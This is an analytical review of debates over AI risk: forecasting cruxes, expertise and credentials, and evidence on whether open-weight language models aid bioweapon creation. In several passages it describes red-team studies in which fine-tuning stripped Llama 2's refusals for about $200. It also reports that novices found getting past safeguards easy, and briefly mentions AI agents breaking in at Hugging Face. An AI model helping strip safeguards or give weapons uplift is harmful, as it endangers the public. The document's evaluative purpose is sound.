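The institute gives an illustration of a fairly informative crux. A sceptic starts at 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some warning sign by 2030. If it appears, she will go up to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 0.41 percent. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely they are:

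0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The warning sign would more than triple her estimate, but she would still be far below someone who starts at 25 percent. This is why even the METR question was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Most of the disagreement was about events after 2030, which no early test could settle.

The sceptics were clear that a real demonstration of a dangerous ability would persuade them, though theoretical arguments usually didn't. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is closer to such a demonstration than anything available during the project, so it would be worth asking the same people for new estimates.

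"Sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another said that either side's forecast was high enough to require the same policy response. Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group was about timing. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group.

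An earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated several threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

AI researchers may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, even when they came away with a more detailed view of the problem.

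### Comparing the three designs

| | Gates | Field | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 AI researchers | 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students | 22 forecasters and specialists |
| Exposure | One conversation of 40 to 60 minutes | One short text | Eight weeks of debate |
| Beliefs measured before and after | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison group | None | Readers of a WIRED article | None |
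| Follow-up after months | Yes | No | No |
| Main result | 51% reported a lasting effect | No significant change | 25% to 20%, and 0.10% to 0.12% |

Gates asked whether the interview had any lasting effect, while the other two projects measured whether people moved in a particular direction, so the bottom row doesn't establish that conversation works and reading doesn't. The forecasters learned to explain their opponents' case well, so many of them might also have answered yes to Gates's question.

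The participants also differed in how much they had already thought about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they had probably heard many of the arguments. Most of Gates's interviewees had not thought much about AI fifty years ahead. Newcomers may change their minds more easily, as the audience at the Harvard event did. Gates saw a hint of this pattern in the interviews but found it hard to be sure.

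Only Field's study assigned arguments at random, which makes it the best of the three for showing cause and effect. But it also had the weakest exposure to the arguments, and its groups were very small. Nobody appears to have combined random assignment with conversations as long as Gates's and a follow-up several months later.

### Would an argument about open weights go differently?

A search for newer work found no study that presented AI researchers with an argument about open weights and measured their response. Existing results are an uncertain guide to how they would respond, because not all of the objections to other risk arguments apply to arguments about open weights.

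Several of the most common responses assume that somebody stays in control of the AI system. Some researchers aren't worried because they expect people to monitor a system or turn it off, but they are picturing one that runs on its developer's servers. For an open-weight model, they would have to explain who monitors it once thousands of people have their own copies. The testing objection still holds for open-weight models, but only for tests that developers run before release.

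The case against releasing a particular model is also less theoretical than the arguments in these studies. It usually concerns misuse, which some of Gates's interviewees already considered the bigger problem, and testers can measure whether a model finds software flaws. People who distrust long chains of reasoning might therefore take it more seriously. But accepting it would mean giving up open-weight models that many researchers use, whereas they can agree that a hypothetical AI chief executive might mislead its owners without giving up anything.

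## When is it reasonable to dismiss a safety argument because its author is not a machine-learning expert?

An author's background matters most when readers have to take the author's word for a claim. If a philosopher claims, without evidence, that anyone can remove a new model's safeguards in an afternoon, it is sensible to wait to hear from someone who has tried. If she cites a published test, her background hardly matters, because readers can look at the test. Most safety arguments contain claims from several fields, so an author may deserve trust on some premises but not others.

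The dismissals documented below come from the debate over AI risk in general, particularly existential risk. The theories of expertise and the worked example also apply to open-weight release.

### Four kinds of dismissal

Some people judge safety arguments by their authors' credentials. In an undated blog post, *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald answers that "they don't". He relies on ten AI specialists who had given their opinions on a website five years earlier. Eight thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, and two thought it likely or near certain. MacDonald then lists the sceptics' citation counts and h-indexes. (A researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers that others have cited at least ten times each.) These numbers measure how much other researchers use someone's work, not whether that person has ever studied the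 question. A virologist would have no machine-learning citations, however good her safety argument was.

Others ask whether the author has ever built an AI system. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied warnings about AI from famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. He calls them "expanding experts" because they have undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk covering the same period, he says that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. Galanos traced the effect of such statements on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended including them. His complaint is about who advises governments, and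 it could be justified even if the warnings were correct.

The warnings also had some support from inside the field. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and one other author in writing a 2014 newspaper article that called it a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) responded to the publicity around Musk and Hawking with a survey of the most-cited AI scientists. These scientists shared one of the main premises behind the warnings. They strongly expected machines to match typical humans in most professions this century, though they found it hard to say when.

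A technical error is a better reason for doubt, because it concerns what the author wrote. The engineer Eric Drexler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety studies assume, without examining the idea, that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Animals inherited a drive to survive from ancestors that had to stay alive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such ancestry. His objection is strong against anyone who simply assumes that an AI will want to live. It is weaker against the shutdown argument that Vael Gates put to researchers, in which a system avoids being switched off only because it has a task to finish. But that argument assumes a single system pursuing one goal over time, which Drexler also thinks people take for granted.

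How much a technical error weakens a safety argument depends on whether the conclusion relies on it. Suppose a campaigner writes that a model contains a copy of the whole internet, and that nobody can recall its weights after publication. The first claim is wrong, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. If she had written that developers can switch off downloaded copies remotely, and concluded that release is safe, the error would ruin her argument. Even a harmless mistake gives readers some reason to check her other technical claims. Claims by well-known figures in technology warrant checking too, and *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, subjects their public claims about AI to technical scrutiny.

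Finally, critics say that a warning comes from fiction or philosophy. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there was in 1950. "Ghost stories are contagious," she added, in a magazine article reposted by The Living Library. Karanam quotes a researcher in the UCL survey who complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

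Whittaker's remark about evidence is a real objection, and an advocate can answer it with evidence, including incidents that have happened since. Her remark about ghost stories only suggests why people believe the warnings. Similarly, a philosopher's thought experiment can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but someone still has to find out whether the premises are true. It is therefore reasonable to ask a philosopher how they know the premises are true, but not to dismiss the argument just because it is philosophy.

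### Understanding a field without working in it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, asked how far beyond qualified scientists a society should look for technical advice. They think this should depend on people's knowledge and experience, certified or not. In a specialised dispute, such as whether an experiment has detected gravitational waves, they would leave the technical judgement to the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theory bear directly on it, who may number only a dozen. They would treat other scientists as ordinary citizens on that question.

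This standard excludes many AI researchers as well as outsiders. For example, a researcher who has spent a career on image recognition isn't in the core-set on whether a language model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. The core-set may well include hobbyists who regularly remove safeguards, even if they have no degree. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts.

Collins and Evans also distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, which an outsider can acquire through long contact with them. Collins has studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without becoming one, which he discusses in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. He and Evans have also tried to measure interactional expertise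 with the Imitation Game, described on a Cardiff University page. A judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart.

The fact that a critic has never trained a model therefore shows only that she lacks contributory expertise. After years of reading papers and arguing with engineers, she might still be able to spot a badly designed safety test. But Collins and Evans concede that practitioners may be better judges than critics in science, unlike in art, where the work is made for an audience. An outsider with interactional expertise deserves a hearing, but her view on a purely technical point probably deserves less weight than a practitioner's.

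The two sociologists also warn that people slightly outside the core-set become certain sooner than the scientists in it. The scientists constantly hear objections from colleagues, while the others read summaries that leave out most of the doubts. A philosopher who says research has proved a danger, and an engineer from another specialism who says research has disproved it, may both have relied on such summaries.

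### Judging matters outside one's competence

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines expertise as having enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another without the evidence or skill it requires. For example, Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical studies did not support this.

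Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what caused the end-Cretaceous extinction, a question for geologists and climatologists as well as palaeontologists. A specialist who answers alone should be less confident unless she has a good defence, such as that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely show any of these.

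He especially doubts that skills carry over. In one experiment he describes, people solved a puzzle about medicine but then failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. In another, about three-quarters of a group of schoolchildren calculated a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board. They had learned to add and didn't notice that addition couldn't answer this question.

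Levy and Varley take a more lenient view in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that people who make judgments outside their field have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know how and to whom to defer. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, interprets Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, and questions who gets to define those fields.

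Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate questions outside their field, and objects only to their holding confident opinions about them. He suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing on other fields, and recommends working with a colleague from the other field who can test the answer. But it is still unclear who sets the boundaries between fields, which matters for open weights. Virologists are trespassing if AI risk counts as a question within machine learning, but if it also covers what people do with models, engineers are trespassing too.

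### How scientists draw the boundary

Scientists have long argued about who may speak for science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from other activities. He found that this helps a profession that wants to take over a subject from another profession, exclude rivals as amateurs, or protect its independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work.

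His example from 1982 resembles the dispute over open weights. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting published American research. In August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an engineering conference in San Diego, although none was classified. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in September that university research should remain free of restrictions. It argued that open science spreads basic knowledge, not instructions for making hardware, and that the Soviet Union got most of its useful technology through purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It also argued that secrecy would slow American research, and that this research was the country's best protection.

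Gieryn noticed that the panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied science when it opposed controls, but blurred that line when it reminded politicians how much technology depends on basic science. Both claims can be true, and he didn't accuse the panel of bad faith. Still, drawing the line this way suited scientists who wanted both public money and independence.

The deepfake developers in an earlier section made a similar distinction when they said that technology is neutral and responsibility lies with the user. But the panel's version is harder to apply to weights than to a physics paper, because turning the paper into a weapon takes further research and engineering, whereas someone who downloads weights already has a working model. The remaining obstacles to misuse are outside the file, and the people who train models aren't necessarily the ones who know how large those obstacles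 are.

Experts can benefit from excluding outsiders and still be right to exclude them. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists excluded the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their heads. The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, and they were right about phrenology. One critic, Hamilton, challenged the phrenologist George Combe to name a practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts were already prejudiced, and told his audiences to look at nature for themselves. An advocate of AI safety could answer a similar challenge by naming several machine-learning experts.

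### Dividing one argument by competence

In a hypothetical case, a model can guide people through making a dangerous pathogen, and someone claims that releasing it would let a small group cause mass harm. That claim has at least five parts, and different people know about each.

| Premise | Whose expertise bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model gives correct help with the difficult steps | Engineers who test models, working with virologists who can grade the answers |
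| People can remove its safeguards | Engineers, and hobbyists who have done it |
| A group with this help could overcome the practical obstacles | Laboratory biologists |
| Some groups would try | Terrorism researchers, criminologists and intelligence analysts |
| The benefits of openness don't justify the risk | Economists, security engineers and users of open models on the size of the benefits; citizens and their representatives on whether they are worth it |

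The engineer lacks expertise in the laboratory work, the virologist lacks expertise in the safeguards, and neither knows much about how many people want to commit mass murder. Even assessing the premise about the model requires both of them, since the virologist may not know how to get the best answers out of it and the engineer may not recognise a wrong answer.

The last premise is different because part of it isn't technical. Collins and Evans distinguish the rights people have as experts from the rights they have as citizens. Security engineers can estimate how many attacks open models help to prevent, but they have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept in return.

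The other four premises can go into a rough formula:

chance of an attack = m × [1 − (1 − s × o)ᴺ]

m is the chance that the model's help is good enough, s is the chance that a group gets a version without safeguards, and o is the chance that such a group overcomes the obstacles. N is the number of groups that try. In this simplified example, the groups succeed or fail independently, and none could succeed without the model.

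Suppose m is 0.5, s is 0.8 and o is 0.005. The chance of an attack is about 0.4 percent if two groups try and about 17 percent if a hundred try. If an engineer then shows that safeguards are twice as hard to remove as everyone thought, s falls to 0.4, and the chance with a hundred groups falls to about 9 percent. Her correction is valuable, but the number of groups affects the result much more, and she knows no more about that number than the virologist does.

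The formula also implies that one specialist can be enough to defeat the argument. If an engineer demonstrates that the model's answers are useless, m is zero and the argument fails, regardless of anyone's views about terrorists. A biologist could also defeat it by showing that no small group could do the laboratory work. Establishing the argument is harder, because it needs support from every field in the table. A technical critic can therefore reject an outside argument on technical grounds alone if she refutes a premise, but not by pointing out that its author is a virologist, since that doesn't change m.

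An outsider can avoid much of the problem by making conditional claims, which Ballantyne treats as part of an expert's own field. A virologist might say, "If the model reliably gives correct help with these steps, trained students could do the rest." She has made no claim about machine learning, so a critic who disputes her statement has to discuss virology.

### The case for deferring to engineers

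Still, people who work with models every day have evidence that outsiders lack. They know which impressive demonstrations fail under slightly different conditions and which weaknesses disappear in the next version. Many outsiders learn about models from news reports and company announcements. An argument about a dangerous model usually starts with a claim about what the model can do, so a mistake there affects the rest of the argument.

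Busy people also can't investigate every warning. Ballantyne cites psychological research showing that people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know, so an outsider's confidence is a poor guide. A minister with an hour to learn about a model's abilities would do better to talk to someone who has tested the model than to an eloquent philosopher. This is a good reason to defer to machine-learning experts on an argument's technical premises, but not on its premises about other subjects, such as pathogens.

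The number of people who warn about AI may also make the case for concern look stronger than it is. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, sustained by online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They say its culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

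People who learned an argument from the same source don't provide independent confirmation of it. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 20 people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement counts as about two independent opinions. Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety advocates. Agreement among engineers who trained in the same departments and work for the same few companies should also count for less, so this is a reason to give less weight to the number of people on both sides.

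Field found that AI safety researchers were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts than other respondents, particularly with difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. This difference is smaller than the stereotype suggests, but his sample included very few safety researchers.

### The case against

Anyone who defers to the builders of AI has to choose which ones, because they disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* Three of the five experts in that article said AI poses no existential risk. LeCun has called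 the warnings "preposterously ridiculous", and Field reports that he considers the probability effectively zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent.

With specialists this far apart, an outsider's lack of credentials can't show that the outsider is wrong. Hinton and Bengio share many of the outsiders' concerns. A critic who would discuss the premises of an argument from Hinton should do the same when a philosopher makes that argument. The concern also isn't a recent arrival from outside the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control theory, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines could come to dominate people.

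Because Hinton supports the philosopher's argument, critics can't dismiss it as a view held only by people outside machine learning. His support doesn't prove the philosopher right, and his views on extinction don't settle what to do about open weights.

Deferring to either Hinton or LeCun is also a problem because building AI and predicting what it will do to the world are different skills. This is one reason the UCL team objected to asking researchers for probabilities. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes that AI researchers have tended to make strong claims and bold predictions since the field's early days. He blames vague core concepts, researchers' worldviews and the temptation to exploit the excitement around AI.

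Ballantyne compares trespassers to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it. The sensible response is to ask him to play. The equivalent test for a forecaster is a record of accurate predictions, which neither an engineering career nor a philosophy degree provides. Superforecasters have such records, and most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project were on the sceptical side, which is some evidence for that side. But they earned their records on questions that were settled soon enough to score, and nobody has a record of predicting what AI will have done by 2100.

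## What happened when biosecurity specialists argued against open weights?

In October 2023, researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued that publishing the weights of more capable models would help malicious people cause pandemics. Critics replied that the experiment behind this claim lacked a necessary comparison, and one of the researchers largely agreed. Three controlled studies of planning and laboratory work have since found that language models gave no statistically significant help, but even the most recent study used models from mid-2025.

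The original argument and the replies were about open weights, but the later experiments measured how much language models help people, whether or not the weights are public.

### The 2023 exercise

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in biology. Each pretended to be a terrorist trying to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that probably wouldn't spread today, because most people have some immunity to it.

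The participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. Meta had trained one version to refuse harmful requests, and outside developers had altered the other to answer them. Participants could also search the web.

Participants were told to state their intentions openly, which no real terrorist would do. The researchers wanted to know about future models with perfect safeguards, which did not exist. Llama 2 almost always refused such blatant requests, so its refusals could stand in for perfect safeguards. The altered version then showed how much protection would remain after someone tampered with the published weights.

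The altered version of Meta's model nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful than the original. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. The researchers, who had a private checklist of what was needed, got everything from the altered model in under an hour. They acknowledged that a user would have to recognise and ignore its mistakes. A critic commenting on *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant*, a post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that anyone who could do that would already be an expert.

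Gopal and colleagues wrote that existing models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but that future ones would. Training Llama 2 had cost millions of dollars, whereas altering it cost about $200. They argued that future models will be better tutors and make fewer mistakes, and that if the weights are public, anyone will be able to get that help, however good the original safeguards were.

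The specialists proposed legal liability rather than a ban. A developer who published weights, or failed to keep them secure, would have to pay for any resulting catastrophe above a set size and carry insurance against it, much as the owners of nuclear power plants do. Insurers would then want good safety tests, and a model with no feasible route to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure.

The exercise had no group that used only the internet, so nobody can calculate how much the model added to what the participants could have found anyway. Its comparison of two versions of the model shows the effect of removing the safeguards, but not whether the model is more useful than a search engine.

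Gopal and colleagues expected this objection. They argued that even if the information is available elsewhere, models make it easier to understand the information and judge whether a plan is feasible, and that this ease affects what people do. This is plausible, but the exercise didn't compare the model's ease of use with a search engine's either.

### What the critics wanted to see

The most detailed criticism came from 1a3orn, an anonymous technology and science blogger. For the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed up the sources on biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn was looking for evidence of two things:

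- that language models provide information people can't easily get from textbooks or the internet
- that a lack of this information is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon

The second matters because the main obstacle could be something other than information. Anyone can read about atomic physics, for example, but few people can get refined uranium.

1a3orn found no good evidence in any of the sources. The best they offered were statements from Anthropic about tests whose data the company hadn't published. In the most frequently cited experiment, students questioned chatbots, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. 1a3orn then read a later paper by Gopal and colleagues, which involved some of the same MIT researchers, and found that it also lacked an internet-only group.

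The essay also complained that these experiments could not have come out in favour of open models. One way to express this is with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model adds to the danger) / P(result if it adds nothing)

A model without safeguards will answer alarming questions whether or not a search engine would have done just as well. Since the result is about equally likely in both cases, it should hardly change a reader's mind about the danger. The exercise is much better evidence that people can remove safeguards once a model's weights are published, which 1a3orn did not dispute.

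1a3orn also rewrote a paragraph of the paper as if search engines were a new invention, replacing language models with "Google search", and the result works equally well as an argument against Google. An argument based on ease of use therefore needs some estimate of how much easier the model makes things. The difference could still be large, since a model that answers follow-up questions may be far more useful than a list of links.

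The marginal-risk test applies the same standard more systematically. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* traces it to a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues asked readers to judge open models relative to closed ones or existing technology. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues published their six-step version, applied it to seven studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Gopal and colleagues had specified the threat and partly addressed existing defences, but had omitted the other four steps, including the existing level of risk and any evidence of added risk.

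Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. When they applied their test to fake sexual images of real people, they did find considerable marginal risk from open image models, because these models had already made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce.

Hardly any of this criticism was about machine learning, and a virologist could have written most of 1a3orn's essay. Judging whether the internet already provides the information takes enough biology to evaluate the search results, and judging whether information is the main obstacle takes laboratory experience. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology, for instance, thought that most of the barriers were practical.

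### The authors' standing and their funder

1a3orn also criticised the people involved, calling some of the researchers "ostensibly scientists", but complained mainly about their funding. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the forecasters' debate project described earlier, had funded the paper by Gopal and colleagues. According to 1a3orn, it had also given about $1.4 million to SecureBio and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

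1a3orn suggested that the foundation either was sincerely curious and overlooked the missing comparison group, or wanted papers to cite in support of a ban it already favoured. The truth could also lie in between. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* thought that readers there should care more about this charge than about the quality of any one paper.

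The comment thread on *Propaganda or Science* contains two good replies. A researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember the foundation asking for a specific piece of work only once. 1a3orn had cited a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle, and another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded that institute too.

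The lack of a comparison group would be just as serious a flaw if the researchers had paid for the exercise themselves, and anyone can see it by reading the paper. Funding is a better reason for doubt when readers can't check a claim, as with Anthropic's unpublished tests. It can also influence which studies get done.

Supporters of open models had interests too. The marginal-risk paper had 25 authors, including employees of Meta, which was publishing open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Rejecting the paper's test because of those affiliations would mean dismissing it over its authors' motives.

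The blogger 1a3orn was anonymous, so nobody could check their qualifications. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a number of AI researchers still shared 1a3orn's essay on social media. They may have liked its conclusion, but they evidently didn't require proof of credentials before sharing it.

### A concession, and what remained in dispute

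One of the paper's authors replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science* and agreed that a search-engine group would have made the exercise more rigorous. The author said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

The author stood by the claim about future models and asked the sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. If models help people develop medicines, they should also help people with worse intentions, because much of the knowledge is the same.

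1a3orn used this overlap to argue that keeping weights private would achieve little if a tutor in ordinary biology is nearly as useful to a terrorist as a tutor in weapons. The terrorist could then get nearly as much help from a closed model as from an open one by asking innocent-sounding questions. This argument depends on how many of the important questions a terrorist can disguise, which neither side had measured.

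1a3orn also rejected the insurance proposal as effectively a ban, and doubted that much open-source software would exist today if its developers had needed catastrophe insurance in 1995. The comparison is hard to assess because insurance for a harmless model was supposed to cost nothing, so much depends on whether insurers would believe that a particular model was harmless.

The two sides also disagreed about whether they were discussing present or future models. Several people who worried about AI risk complained that critics kept attacking a claim about existing models that nobody serious had made. The policy paper had a footnote denying that claim. Another commenter replied that one of the MIT paper's authors had recently said the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. A member of the AI safety community answered that they had been among the main people disputing that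 remark. 1a3orn noticed that the policy paper's factual claims were about models in the indefinite future, while its recommendations were for the present.

The press was less careful. Vox wrote in a headline that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", which Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Secrecy made the disagreement harder to resolve. A SecureBio employee said in the thread that biosecurity specialists often base their views partly on evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The employee acknowledged that this is awkward, because outsiders can't correct a specialist who has misunderstood secret evidence.

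1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret information should be exceptionally careful with everything they can publish, for example by saying in advance what would prove them wrong and paying trusted opponents to work with them. That seems a fair request. The public still couldn't see the evidence, but at least somebody with a reason to find mistakes would have looked at it.

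### Adding the missing comparison

In January 2024, two research teams published experiments in which some groups of participants had only the internet to help them. The first appeared in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. RAND recruited 15 teams of three people and asked each team to plan a biological attack (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots.

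Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between teams with chatbots and teams without them. According to DailyAI, the teams with chatbots did marginally worse, and no team produced a workable plan. RAND also added a team with extensive experience with language models, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

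Walsh thinks RAND overstated its findings when it said that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. The teams in its study planned attacks, but nobody tried to carry them out. Mouton himself warned that future models might help attackers even if current ones did not.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

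The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. This estimate uses the same formula applied earlier to the Chinese experiment on message sources.

OpenAI's results were not statistically significant, but it had made many comparisons and therefore required stronger evidence before calling any result significant. Walsh reports that critics thought this correction inappropriate, and that the results would have been significant without it. Such a correction reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. In most research a false alarm is the worse mistake, but with biological weapons, missing a real effect may well be worse.

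The scoring could also have hidden some differences. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone with one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing.

These studies tested what Gopal and colleagues had only assumed, and found that the chatbots of the time gave little or no help. The studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In December 2024, a review titled *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. It recommended studying every stage from idea to attack, because a model that helps with one stage may make no difference if another is still too difficult.

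### The government's conclusion and OpenAI's own release

The US government was considering the same evidence. An executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. In 2024, after a public consultation, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that restrictions on open weights were not yet justified.

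NTIA's *Public Safety*, the misuse chapter of its report, says that no existing model, open or closed, offers more help with such weapons than the internet does. It cites no study for this, and slightly earlier it calls the comparison with search engines unclear. It also says that future models may be dangerous, particularly if developers train them on confidential data or greatly improve their multi-step reasoning. Like 1a3orn, NTIA notes that lack of information may not be the main obstacle.

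A possible compromise is to leave dangerous knowledge out of published models. Gopal and colleagues trained the altered Llama 2 further on virology papers and reported that it did not become noticeably more capable. 1a3orn complained that the paper included no test of this, but pointed out that if it was true, a developer could leave virology out of a model and users would find it hard to put back.

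The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was less optimistic. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Center reported that somebody had fine-tuned an open biological model on virus data within a month of its release. That shows how quickly people will try to add knowledge that a model lacks, though the quoted passage has no information on how well the fine-tuned model worked.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it tested whether the model was safe to publish by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. It reported that even this version did not reach what the company calls "High" capability and added little to what other open models could already do.

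These tests took account of both sides of the 2023 dispute. OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards, as Gopal and colleagues had warned, and compared the result with existing models, as their critics had demanded. But it tested the model's answers, not whether people could use them. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, although it asked outside experts to review its methods.

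### The novice trial

Unlike these studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) required participants to work in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting techniques that have both harmless and harmful uses. They registered their plans in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

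Of the novices with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. These percentages correspond to about four people and five people. The ratio between them is about 0.8, but with so few successes the uncertainty is enormous:

0.8 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)) ≈ 0.2 to 2.8

Taken literally, this means the models could have made novices nearly three times as likely to succeed, or much less likely. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

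The trial does show that the language models of mid-2025 did not turn the typical beginner into a competent laboratory worker. Even at the top of that range, fewer than one in five novices with a model would have completed the tasks.

A lack of biological knowledge in the models does not explain this result. Hong and colleagues note that the best models already beat experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In a separate 2026 experiment on computer-based problems, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The difference between the two results supports 1a3orn's suspicion that information is not the main obstacle, at least for beginners.

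About 90 percent of the participants in the computer experiment also said they had little difficulty finding sensitive information despite the safeguards. If safeguards are that weak, publishing a model's weights adds less risk than it would if closed models were secure.

### What biosecurity experts forecast

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, but about 7 percent did. Most respondents also expected language models to be more useful than they were.

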